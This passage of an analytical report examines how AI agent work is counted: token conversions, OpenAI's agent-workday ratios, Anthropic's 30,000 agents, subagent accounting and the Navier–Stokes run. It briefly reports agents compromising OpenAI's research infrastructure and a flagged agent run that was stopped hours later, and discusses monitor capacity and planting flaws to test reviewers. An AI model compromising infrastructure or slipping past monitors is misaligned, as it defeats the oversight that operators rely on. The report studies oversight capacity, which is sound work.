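The software around the model, or scaffolding, also matters because it controls what the model reads, which tools it has and when it should stop. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between scaffolds running the same model. Better scaffolding that halved the tokens per task would also halve the apparent workforce, even though the company would get the same work done. Using fewer tokens in one place can also raise the total cost. In another experiment the paper cites, removing 38% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

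Token counts vary between runs even when the model, scaffolding and task are fixed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive runs of a coding problem generally used twice as many tokens as the cheapest runs of the same problem.

Switching to a smaller model can raise a token-based count of workers while lowering a brain-based one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, and a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives a 13-fold annual fall since 2023. Companies can therefore move the same work to smaller, cheaper models. Each task then takes less computation, which lowers the brain-based count, but the token count rises if the smaller model needs more attempts. Li found that capacity for running agents has grown faster than computing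 power, so the two counts would diverge even if the model stayed the same.

Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that tokens track output only loosely in ordinary work. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Commits are an imperfect measure because they leave out design, analysis and review, which engineers in the company's survey often used agents for. The engineers also chose when to use agents, so the 10% doesn't measure the effect of giving someone twice the tokens. Even so, the finding rules out treating a doubling of tokens as a doubling of labour without further evidence.

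Token use inside AI companies has grown much faster than that. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Rereading can't explain the increase, because they counted only output tokens. Some of the increase must come from researchers handing new work to agents, and some probably comes from longer reasoning and more attempts per task. Converting tokens to working days at a fixed rate would count all of it as a fiftyfold increase in digital workers within seven months.

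### Tasks that AI can already do

Denain and colleagues restrict their figure of 7 million to tasks that AI systems could perform in 2025. They say OpenAI could not have done the jobs of 7 million employees, because people can do many things that the models can't do with any amount of computation. If agents can do two fifths of a researcher's tasks, even a million digital workers can do none of the other three fifths.

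The restriction matters especially for AI research because, at the thinking-speed rate, AI companies' tokens already convert to far more workers than the companies employ. Denain and colleagues estimate that frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. If OpenAI had put all 19 trillion daily tokens into AI research and had just matched the work of those 10,000 people, each second of human work would have taken about 66,000 tokens, compared with eight at the thinking-speed rate.

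When AI systems first do as much research as people, the average token will probably be worth far less than a second of a researcher's time. The systems will compensate by reasoning at length, trying many solutions and dividing problems into small pieces. This assumes that more tokens can make up for less ability, which they can't if no model can do a necessary step at all. But anyone who converted tokens at the thinking-speed rate then would count 80 million researchers when the output matched that of 10,000.

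A usable conversion rate for research has to come from research tasks. A company could time its own researchers on a sample of their work, give the same tasks to its agents, and record every output token the agents generate, including those from failed attempts and subagents. It would have to repeat this for each new model and each major change to the scaffolding, and publish the rate alongside any headcount derived from it.

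## Reading the agent counts that laboratories publish

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much their own staff use agents. The best-known figures count agents or hours of runtime, so they don't require converting tokens into working days. Readers still need to know which agents the company counted and whose working hours it compared them with.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

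OpenAI calculated its ratio by dividing the total time that agents ran in its research organisation by the time people worked there. Until June 2026 the agents ran for less time than the people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or about 25 hours, roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The ratio had reached 5.7, or about 46 hours, in the company's November follow-up, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The Rundown AI calls this an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting level of about half an agent-workday per human workday.

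OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If managers use agents less than experimenters do, the ratio for experimenters is higher than 3.1. OpenAI's data on agent time also cover most but not all use of coding agents.

OpenAI did not define runtime in its September report. OpenAI's earlier *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures use in hours of "agent turns", which normally run from a person's request to the agent's reply. If the ratio in the September report uses the same unit, it leaves out the time an agent waits for a person but includes the time it waits for a test to finish. By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users across the company were running more than 60 hours of agent turns a day. The average researcher's 46 hours in November was already about three quarters of that.

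Agent use was very uneven across researchers. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The mean was therefore at least $940, even if everyone below the median spent nothing. Runtime is probably skewed in the same way, which would put the typical researcher below the average of 3.1 agent-workdays a day.

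The dollar figures value tokens at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they would change with those prices even if usage stayed the same. By October the median was $2,400, four times the August figure, while average runtime had risen by only 84%. The median may have risen faster because typical researchers caught up with the heavy users, or because they moved to more expensive models. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the top researchers.

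OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, using each person's highest count in a day and including subagents. In the November figures, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four. Yet 46 hours of runtime in a 24-hour day means an average of only 1.9 agents running. A researcher who starts one agent that briefly opens three subagents reaches a peak of four, perhaps with less than an hour of total runtime.

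### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic instead published a count of concurrent agents, with about 30,000 doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites this number as evidence that companies are handing their research over to agents.

"At any one time" suggests a typical level rather than a peak. But the typical level during office hours could be far higher than an average that includes nights and weekends. Anthropic's monitoring statistics from the same publication cover only its most-used internal platform. The agent count seems to as well, in which case it excludes agents on other systems.

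Anthropic's employment study also reports that agents did six hours of interactive work for every hour that employees worked in August. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that this ratio covers only agents that employees direct themselves, not fleets that run autonomously. Agent hours first overtook human hours in March, but that comparison included both kinds of agent, so the rise from one to six understates the growth.

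### Putting the two companies on one scale

If 30,000 agents run all day, they total 720,000 agent-hours, or 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. Dividing the agent-workdays by 3,500 gives about 26 per employee, eight times OpenAI's ratio for the same month.

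Most of that gap could come from the assumptions. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If that applied to all 30,000 agents, the 26 would fall to about 5. The figure also depends on the agents' hours. They may keep running at weekends, when most employees don't work, or the count may describe only the working day.

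| When 30,000 agents are running | Agent-workdays per human workday, no waiting | The same, with 80% waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours a day, five days a week | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| All day, five days a week | 26 | 5.1 |
| All day, every day | 36 | 7.2 |

The headcount is another source of error because it covers the whole company, while the agents in the count do research and engineering. If half the employees worked in those areas, every ratio in the table would double. The headcount is also from October, and Anthropic had tripled in size over the previous year. At that pace it would have had about 2,900 employees in August, which would raise every ratio by a fifth.

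The 80% and the 30,000 come from different studies. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the 80% to Wilmers and colleagues, and Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, specifies that it describes interactive sessions. Autonomous agents don't wait for a person, so cutting the whole 30,000 to a fifth is too large a reduction.

The six-to-one ratio gives a rough idea of how much to cut. If 3,500 employees work 40 hours a week, six agent-hours for each of their hours make 840,000 agent-hours a week, or an average of 5,000 interactive agents around the clock. That leaves two ways to explain the 30,000, if the count includes waiting sessions and holds day and night:

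- If the 5,000 includes agents waiting for a person, only 1,000 of them are active at a given moment. The other 25,000 agents run autonomously, so about 26,000 are active in total.
- If the 5,000 counts only active agents, they belong to 25,000 open sessions, most of them waiting. Only 5,000 agents run autonomously, and about 10,000 are active in total.

Another of Anthropic's statistics supports the first explanation. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues calculate a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. Thirty thousand agents running nonstop would run for about 5 million hours a week, so each transcript would cover three to six minutes on average. Sessions that mostly wait for a person would usually last longer, but automated jobs and subagents could easily be that short. The evidence is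 weak, because the transcripts may include work outside research and engineering, and one session may produce several of them. Still, it suggests that many of the 30,000 are brief automated runs and that the correction for waiting should be small.

The most comparable figures from the two companies are Anthropic's six agent-hours per human hour and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Both are ratios of agent time to human time, and both describe August. Taken at face value, they show that Anthropic's employees used about twice as much agent time per person. The true gap might be larger, because Anthropic's ratio leaves out autonomous agents and includes employees in departments such as law and finance, who probably use agents less than researchers do. But if Anthropic counted the time its agents spent waiting for people and OpenAI didn't, the comparable figure for Anthropic is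 1.2, well below OpenAI's. The published numbers therefore don't show which company gets more agent work per person.

Comparing a company's figures over time is safer, provided that the company keeps its definitions the same. OpenAI's ratio rose from 3.1 to 5.7 within about three months, and no plausible change in staff size would explain that. The 3.1 figure, however, comes from an unusual period. OpenAI paused some training after agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, and on 7 August it restricted work with its new Astra model. Researchers moved much of the affected computing to other models, so the effect on their use of coding agents is unclear, but some of the rise may be a return to normal.

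### Why 5.7 agent-workdays is not a 5.7-fold speed-up

OpenAI expects research progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures, for two main reasons. First, experiments need computing power, which more agents don't supply. Second, as agents take over the tasks easiest to automate, researchers spend more of their time on the rest, and those tasks increasingly limit the pace of research. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and left the other half unchanged, the researcher would be only twice as fast, regardless of total agent runtime.

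OpenAI also reports that agent use grew in every category of research work between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

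Runtime is also a flawed measure of work because it rises when agents get slower. If OpenAI served the same model at twice the speed, each task would take fewer hours, and the ratio could fall from 5.7 towards 3 even though the researchers would get the same results sooner.

A survey in the November follow-up points to a much smaller effect. The Rundown AI reports that the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so the agents add two thirds of a colleague per person, far less than 5.7. The question was hypothetical, and a respondent may have been thinking of the least productive 40% of the team. Still, this is the only one of these figures based on what users say the agents are worth to them.

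Reviewing the agents' work takes time too. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, cites an estimate from Anthropic's employment study in the commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. An employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read one week of output from their agents, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The output must be about 8.5 million tokens at the reading speed the estimate assumes, 250 words a minute. At the task-based rate of Denain and colleagues, that equals between one and eleven days of human work per week, or the help of between a fifth of a colleague and two colleagues.

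Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent idle does little harm if the person directing it is doing something more useful, so a company that reduced the 80% of time its agents spend waiting might only produce more text that nobody has time to check.

### Whether the ratios are still informative

Pistillo and colleagues object to measures of the quantity of agent work, such as agent-workdays per human workday, the volume of code and the share of code that agents write. They argue that these measures are already saturated or soon will be. In their view, agents work so fast and companies use them so freely that any ratio of AI to human work will be inflated from now on. Such a ratio will be a poor measure of how far a company has handed control of its research to agents, which they want governments to track.

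Their example is a mathematical project in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Each agent averaged 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a leading model in 2026, so the agents could not have spent much time waiting.

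The project also shows how easily one job could distort the ratio. It used 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 agent-workdays. In a hypothetical research organisation of 1,000 people, a month contains about 21,000 human workdays. The project would add 5.2 to that month's ratio, almost doubling a ratio of 5.7, even though it ran for less than four days and might not have involved most of the staff.

"Saturated" describes some of these measures better than others. The share of code that agents write can't exceed 100%, and at Anthropic it is already above 90%, so it can't rise much further. The ratio of agent time to human time has no ceiling, but if it rose from 5.7 to 57, nobody could tell whether the increase came from better research, longer retries or a few enormous projects. The ratio was more informative at low levels than it is at 5.7, where it rules out little. When OpenAI's researchers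 averaged half an agent-workday a day, agents could not have been doing most of the research unless they worked much faster than people.

The companies' reasons for publishing hold even if the ratio is a poor measure of progress. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says it hopes that releasing them with its methods will encourage other companies to disclose theirs and help the field agree on standards. It acknowledges that measures such as task success would be more informative about progress but are harder to develop and validate. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and wants them to monitor these metrics while the world considers slowing AI development.

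That is a reasonable case, because outsiders can criticise a number only once they have it. It would be stronger if the companies published a few more details, starting with the number of people in the denominator and whether waiting time counts. Neither detail would obviously help a competitor. The outside evaluators could check these details, but their reports may be limited. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research.

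The figures are also repeated without their caveats. OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, an essay about how more capable models expand what customers can afford to do, cites the 3.1 ratio as an example from the company's own staff. A reader could easily mistake the ratio there for a measure of productivity.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report on oversight instead. They propose, among other things, that companies plant flaws in the agents' work and publish the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. This test would show more about whether people still control the research than any count of agents. It would not replace a labour figure, though, because a company could catch every planted flaw whether it ran 300 agents or 30,000.

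## Deciding what counts as one agent

Every published agent count depends on a rule for where one agent ends and the next begins. Software developers set this rule by convention, and conventions differ. One company might log a job as a single agent working for an hour, while another might log the same job as a thousand agents, even though the chips ran the same model on the same text.

The usual definition of an agent doesn't settle whether a team of agents counts as one agent or several. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), treats a system as an agent only if it plans, acts and observes the outcome in a loop. A team of agents does that too, so the definition fits the whole team as well as each member.

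Some companies use the word "agent" even more loosely. Cloudflare, which hosts software for other businesses, lets a single customer account run tens of millions of "Agents" at once. Under that limit, one customer could run far more agents than the 600,000 copies Dean forecast for the leading AI company in late 2027. But the limit comes largely from Cloudflare's limits on the small programs it hosts, so it doesn't indicate how much work any language model is doing.

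### Where software draws the line

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can divide a large job using a workflow, a script that starts subagents, collects their results and determines what runs next. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, one run can start up to 1,000 subagents in total. By default, at most 16 run at the same time, though users can raise this limit to 256. If each subagent took five minutes, a run of 1,000 at the default limit would last about five hours. That run could accurately be described as using 16 agents, counting those running at once, or 1,000, counting all those started.

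The same ambiguity affects the best-known personal account of managing agents. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development, told a conference in June 2026 that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and that on some days the number was in the thousands or tens of thousands (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code…*). According to the full headline, he manages them "at once", but his quoted words could also describe a daily total. At 16 simultaneous agents per workflow, running 10,000 agents at once would require 625 workflows, whereas ten full-sized workflows could start 10,000 agents over a day. Anthropic's staff may have tools with higher limits, so either reading is possible. Cherny also said that another Claude now does the prompting, so "managing" probably means directing a few agents that direct the rest.

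When a Claude session starts subagents itself, the session is also an agent, so it adds one to the count even if it only waits for results. In a workflow, a script coordinates the subagents, and a script isn't an agent. Moving a job from direct coordination by a session to a workflow therefore removes one agent from the count, though the subagents do the same work. The count can also grow because Anthropic lets subagents start their own subagents, down to a set depth.

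Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends workflows for critical tasks because several agents can attempt the same problem independently while others try to refute their answers. If five agents each fix the same bug and the user keeps the best fix, the count is five, but a single agent that wrote five fixes in one session and chose the best would count as one. Claude Code also restarts an agent from its original prompt, up to five times, if its output stops arriving. Anthropic displays these attempts as one agent with a retry number, so six consecutive attempts count as one agent even though each new attempt starts without the previous one's transcript. The same six attempts run in parallel would count as six agents.

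Failures can also inflate a total. Suppose a workflow starts agents A, B, C and D in that order, and B fails while the others finish. If the user relaunches the workflow, Claude Code reuses A's saved result but runs B, C and D again. The job has four tasks and four final results, but it took seven agent runs.

A fork is a new session that begins with a copy of another session's history and then continues separately, as Anthropic explains. Ordinary subagents begin with an empty conversation. If a session works for ten hours and then forks, there are two agents with ten hours of history each, but only ten hours of work have been done. An analyst who added up the tokens in both transcripts would count the shared part twice. Anthropic's *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026) announces that Claude Code now has fork mode on by default. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents is also for August, so the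 new default could have affected it, though nothing published shows by how much.

Long sessions create the opposite problem. When a conversation outgrows the model's context, Claude Code compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. According to Anthropic, a resumed session continues from the latest summary and the messages after the summarised part. The software treats this as the same session, although the model no longer has most of the earlier text. If a user opened a new session and pasted in the same summary, the software would record a second agent, even though the model would be reading nearly the same text.

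The number of agents also depends on whether paused ones are counted. If a workflow reaches a subscriber's usage limit, its agents can wait up to 24 hours for the limit to reset and then continue. Employers record headcount and hours separately, and an employee on leave stays in the headcount but logs no hours. People who report agent counts rarely state whether they include paused agents.

Reviewers are the hardest case, because they may outnumber the agents doing the original work. In a rewrite of Bun, a widely used programming tool, Jarred Sumner had hundreds of agents work in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. They produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. If every file had one writer and two reviewers, two thirds of the agents were reviewers. Under the definition used by Reid and colleagues, an agent must have a loop, so a reviewer that runs the tests and looks again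 is an agent, but one that reads a file once and returns a verdict is not. A company could change its count threefold by switching from one kind of reviewer to the other, perhaps with little change in code quality.

### Invariance under splitting

A measure is invariant under splitting if it stays the same when identical work is divided among more or fewer agents. In the weaker test of this property, the computation stays the same and only the boundaries drawn between agents change. In the stronger test, a different number of agents complete the same task, which changes some of the text they read and write.

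A small example illustrates the measures. One agent could write tests for eight files, spending an hour on each and writing 50 tokens a second, for a total of 1.44 million tokens. Alternatively, a parent agent could start eight subagents, each of which writes tests for one file in an hour while the parent waits.

| Measure | One agent | Parent and eight subagents | Unchanged if only the labels change? | What else changes it |
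|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent count | 1 | 9 | No | Hardware settings, and whether paused agents count |
| Agent-hours | 8 | 9 | No | Chip speed and time spent waiting |
| Output tokens | 1.44 million | 1.44 million plus instructions and reports | Yes | Longer reasoning and repeated attempts |
| Computation | Mostly writing and rereading one long context | Less rereading, more repeated setup | Yes | Model size and caching |
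| Accepted output | Tests for 8 files | Tests for 8 files | Yes | The standard for acceptance |

The concurrent count fails both tests. Agent-hours also depend on how the team is organized, because an hour of work is counted once for the subagent doing it and again for the parent waiting on it. Without that double counting, eight agents working for one hour would give the same total as one agent working for eight. If the parent instead started four coordinators with two workers each, the total would be 13 agent-hours for the same eight hours of writing. If the company described the whole team as a single agent, it would log one agent-hour.

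This could affect OpenAI's published figures. Jungco, citing another outlet, reports that the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday includes subagents. If it also includes the time parent agents spend waiting for them, some of the later rise to 5.7 could come from researchers delegating through more layers.

A company can avoid most of this by recording each instance's active time, excluding time spent waiting for other agents. The figure in the example is then eight hours under either arrangement, no matter how anyone labels the team. Faster chips still lower the figure, as they do for any measure of runtime.

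The number of output tokens doesn't depend on chip speed or on what is labelled an agent. It changes somewhat when the work is reorganised, because the parent agent has to write instructions and the subagents have to report back. This overhead is small if the task divides into independent parts and large if the subagents keep needing information from each other.

Token totals that include input can fall as the number of agents rises. Suppose one agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each turn and rereads everything before them. Over 100 turns, it would reread 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99), or 9.9 million tokens. Ten subagents taking ten turns each would reread a total of 0.9 million, one eleventh as many. The actual reduction is smaller, because each subagent also has to read instructions and files that a single agent would read only once.

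The amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, doesn't change when the same work is relabelled as more or fewer agents, but it does change when the work is reorganised, for the same reasons that total tokens do. It also can't always be assigned to individual agents. Anthropic lets matching subagents in a workflow share a cache, so the system processes their common instructions only once. When Claude Code starts a batch, by default it delays the other subagents for up to five seconds so that they can reuse what the first one has cached. Any division of this shared computation among the subagents is arbitrary, although the total is well defined.

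Accepted output is the only measure in the table that stays the same under both tests, and it is also the closest to what people want to know. But results may take days or months to accept, and the count still depends on how the work is divided. A programmer who submits one large change as ten small ones has ten accepted changes. The measure is even less reliable for research, where a failed experiment may be worth more than a successful one yet produce nothing that anyone would list as an output.

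### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the largest published example of many agents doing a single job. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid motion always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's agents proved that an initially smooth fluid under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Pistillo and colleagues and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* both describe the run as around 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

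OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 88 hours as the time between the launch of the first agents and the solution, and 10,000 as the approximate number of concurrent agents in the group that found it. It does not state that 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. The figure of 110,000 agent-workdays, or 440 years of work at 250 working days a year, assumes that they did.

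The order of events suggests that the runtime was lower. OpenAI first set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving one of these, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. This can't have happened before hour 50, so at most 38 hours remained. If the winning group reached its full size only then, 10,000 agents working for 38 hours would make 47,500 agent-workdays, or 190 years, plus any work a smaller group had done earlier. In the hypothetical organisation of 1,000 people, the run would add about 2.3 to the month's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays, not 5.2.

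The token figures don't settle the matter. If 10,000 agents had written all 130 billion output tokens in the last 38 hours, each would have averaged 95 tokens a second instead of 41, well above the 30 to 60 that leading models ordinarily produced in spring 2026. Some of the tokens probably came from earlier in the run or from other groups, since OpenAI had several groups working on different versions of the problem. If some came from other groups, the total runtime for Navier–Stokes includes time from agents outside the winning group, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those agents there were.

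Converting the same run into human time gives a wide range of answers:

| Basis | Working years |
|---|---|
| Runtime, 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 440 |
| Runtime, 10,000 agents for 38 hours | 190 |
| Output tokens at human thinking speed | about 2,200 |
| Output tokens at the rates from METR's tasks | 65–650 |
| Time for one person to read the output | 3,500–4,500 |

The highest figure is about 70 times the lowest. Pistillo and colleagues' reading estimate is higher than the thinking-speed estimate because people read more slowly than they are assumed to think. It measures how long a person would need to read everything the agents wrote, so it is more relevant to oversight than to labour. The rates from METR's tasks are the most defensible measure of labour, but they come from GPT-5 working on software problems that take a person an hour. Nobody knows how well they apply to a much stronger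 model working on a famous problem in mathematics.

It is also unclear which attempts count as part of the project. OpenAI's agents generated about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. The work on the simpler fluid problem helped with Navier–Stokes, and the other attempts were part of the search for a problem the model could solve. Including all these tokens would multiply the token-based estimates by 2.3, raising the estimate at thinking speed to 5,000 years. The developer Simon Willison estimates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a different, internal model, so neither figure is the run's actual cost.

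While the agents worked, OpenAI also replaced their model with a further-trained version when one became available, and used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. Someone counting the agents could treat the updated ones as the same agents or as replacements, and could include or exclude those that gathered the findings and wrote the Lean proof.

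If OpenAI had called every ten agents a single agent with ten parallel streams, the count would have fallen to 1,000 and the runtime estimate from 440 years to 44, but the tokens, the computation and the proof would have been the same. Alternatively, 5,000 agents writing twice as fast could have produced the same text in the same 88 hours, halving both the count and the runtime.

A true researcher-equivalent can't be calculated for this run. It would be the number of human mathematicians who could have produced the same proof in the same time. Mathematicians had worked on the question for about 90 years without settling it, so there is no human completion time to compare with.

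### Agent identifiers

One option is to give each agent an identifier, as states do with cars and companies, but a registry designed for accountability could be useless for measuring labour. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that controls on AI agents depend on. They are mainly concerned with interactions between agents from different organisations, where an organisation may need to know whose agent it is dealing with. An identifier for that purpose has to lead to someone responsible, but it doesn't have to divide the work into units of equal size.

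Existing software uses identifiers for several different things. In Claude Code, each subagent definition has a unique name, but the name identifies a type of worker, so a workflow could run a hundred copies of a subagent named "code-reviewer". A session ID identifies one conversation and lets a user resume it later. Forking a conversation creates a new session ID, while compacting it keeps the old one. Counting names would give the number of worker types, and counting session IDs would give the number of conversations ever started, including those that ended long ago.

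At least three ways of counting AI systems are defensible, and they give very different answers for Navier–Stokes. If the weights determine identity, all 10,000 agents were one system at any given moment, and the update replaced it with another. If each context is a separate agent, there were about 10,000. If a shared goal determines identity, the winning group was a single agent with many parts. The first is useful for judging whether a flaw in the model would appear everywhere at once, because every copy has the same weights. The second matches how the hardware runs the agents. The third is how a company would describe a project to an outsider.

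Context is the most practical of the three for counting agents, because an operator can observe it directly. The way the agents communicated also gives some support for using it. They sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes while writing 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the messages, but if they were short, most of what each agent wrote stayed in its own context. The boundaries between agents would then match real divisions in the flow of information, making it easier to describe them as 10,000 separate workers than if they had exchanged everything they wrote.

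A good identifier could let outsiders choose their own unit for counting agents, though it would not settle which unit to use. For every instance, an operator could record which agent started it, whether it was new, forked, resumed or retried, how long it was active, and how many tokens it output. An auditor could then count only the top-level agents, include every subagent, or count only those active at a given moment, and compare two companies by the same rule. The logs would have to cover subagents in full, unlike the main log in the trace by Vartziotis and colleagues.

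### What a raw count is good for

The best argument for counting agents is that an operator can do it immediately and with almost no effort. The software that starts the agents already tracks how many are running, while judging their work takes expert time and may have to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic, for example, limits a workflow to 1,000 agents to stop runaway loops, and normally shows a warning once a run has scheduled more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens. A limit on accepted output would not reliably stop a runaway loop, because the loop may never produce any.

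Counts also help estimate how much agents can do before someone stops them. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and someone ended the run two and a half hours after that. In two and a half hours, ten thousand agents can do 25,000 hours of work, or about twelve and a half working years. The activity that investigators have to reconstruct afterwards grows in proportion to the number of agents, though the harm may not.

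Human reviewers have little spare capacity for this. Anthropic's staff review about 50 agent transcripts a week, selected from the roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reviewing them all at 50 a week would take 100 weeks, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency. Splitting a job among a thousand subagents creates a thousand transcripts where there might have been one. The amount of text may be similar, but a reviewer has to work out how the transcripts fit together.

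Coordination also depends on the number of separate agents. A group of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of 10,000 has about 50 million. The Navier–Stokes agents sent far fewer than 50 million messages, so if each message went to a single recipient, most pairs never communicated directly. Still, a mistake or a bad idea could spread between any two agents, and monitoring their communication gets harder as the group grows.

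Dividing a job among a thousand agents with separate contexts creates more places where something can go wrong, so a measure used for oversight should rise when a job is split this way, but not when a company merely changes what it calls an agent. Counting instances with their own contexts meets both requirements reasonably well, provided the company reports whether the number is a total, an average or a peak, and whether it includes agents that are waiting.

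## Adjusting for the quality of the work

An hour of agent runtime may produce a finished experiment, a plausible mistake or nothing at all. Converting runtime into work of a human standard takes four corrections, which the general conversion combines into a single quality factor:

1. the share of tasks that agents finish acceptably
2. the human time spent steering agents, checking their work and repairing it
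3. the skill of the human who serves as the yardstick
4. the share of the job that agents can do at all

These corrections apply to tasks rather than hours, so a company also needs to know how many tasks its agents attempted while they ran. It can then credit each finished task with the time a person would have needed. This calculation doesn't use the agents' speed, so it avoids counting wasted steps twice.

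### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. The rate counts only tasks completed without human intervention. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. The higher rate doesn't necessarily make agents more useful as monitors, because an agent that misses a fault in a training run could waste weeks of computing, while inference code that fails its tests wastes little more than the attempt.

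These estimates come largely from AI. In its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether other agents' sessions succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures. If it still excludes uncertain outcomes, and they make up a fifth of all tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, rather than 46%.

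The September finding that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention is also hard to interpret, because a one-line correction would count the same as an afternoon of debugging.

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that changes in their choices may have affected the trend. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference coding, and agents always succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks. If monitoring grew from a fifth of delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's comparison holds the estimated length of tasks roughly fixed, so a shift towards shorter tasks can't explain much of the reported rise, but a shift towards easier tasks of the same length could.

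The bias can also go the other way. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which lowers the success rate. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. A company whose agents improved quickly could therefore report a flat success rate.

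Giving every model the same test avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) used 170 tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human needs, that the model completes at a given success rate. But such tests may not represent ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that the benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data. For the leading models of September, the benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in the internal data. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers.

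That explanation is plausible, but a horizon at 80% success is a harsh measure of real work because some requests are vague or impossible. If no worker could complete a quarter of requests, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. OpenAI's success rates also fall slowly as tasks get longer, from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at around three hours and 35% at around six hours, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length.

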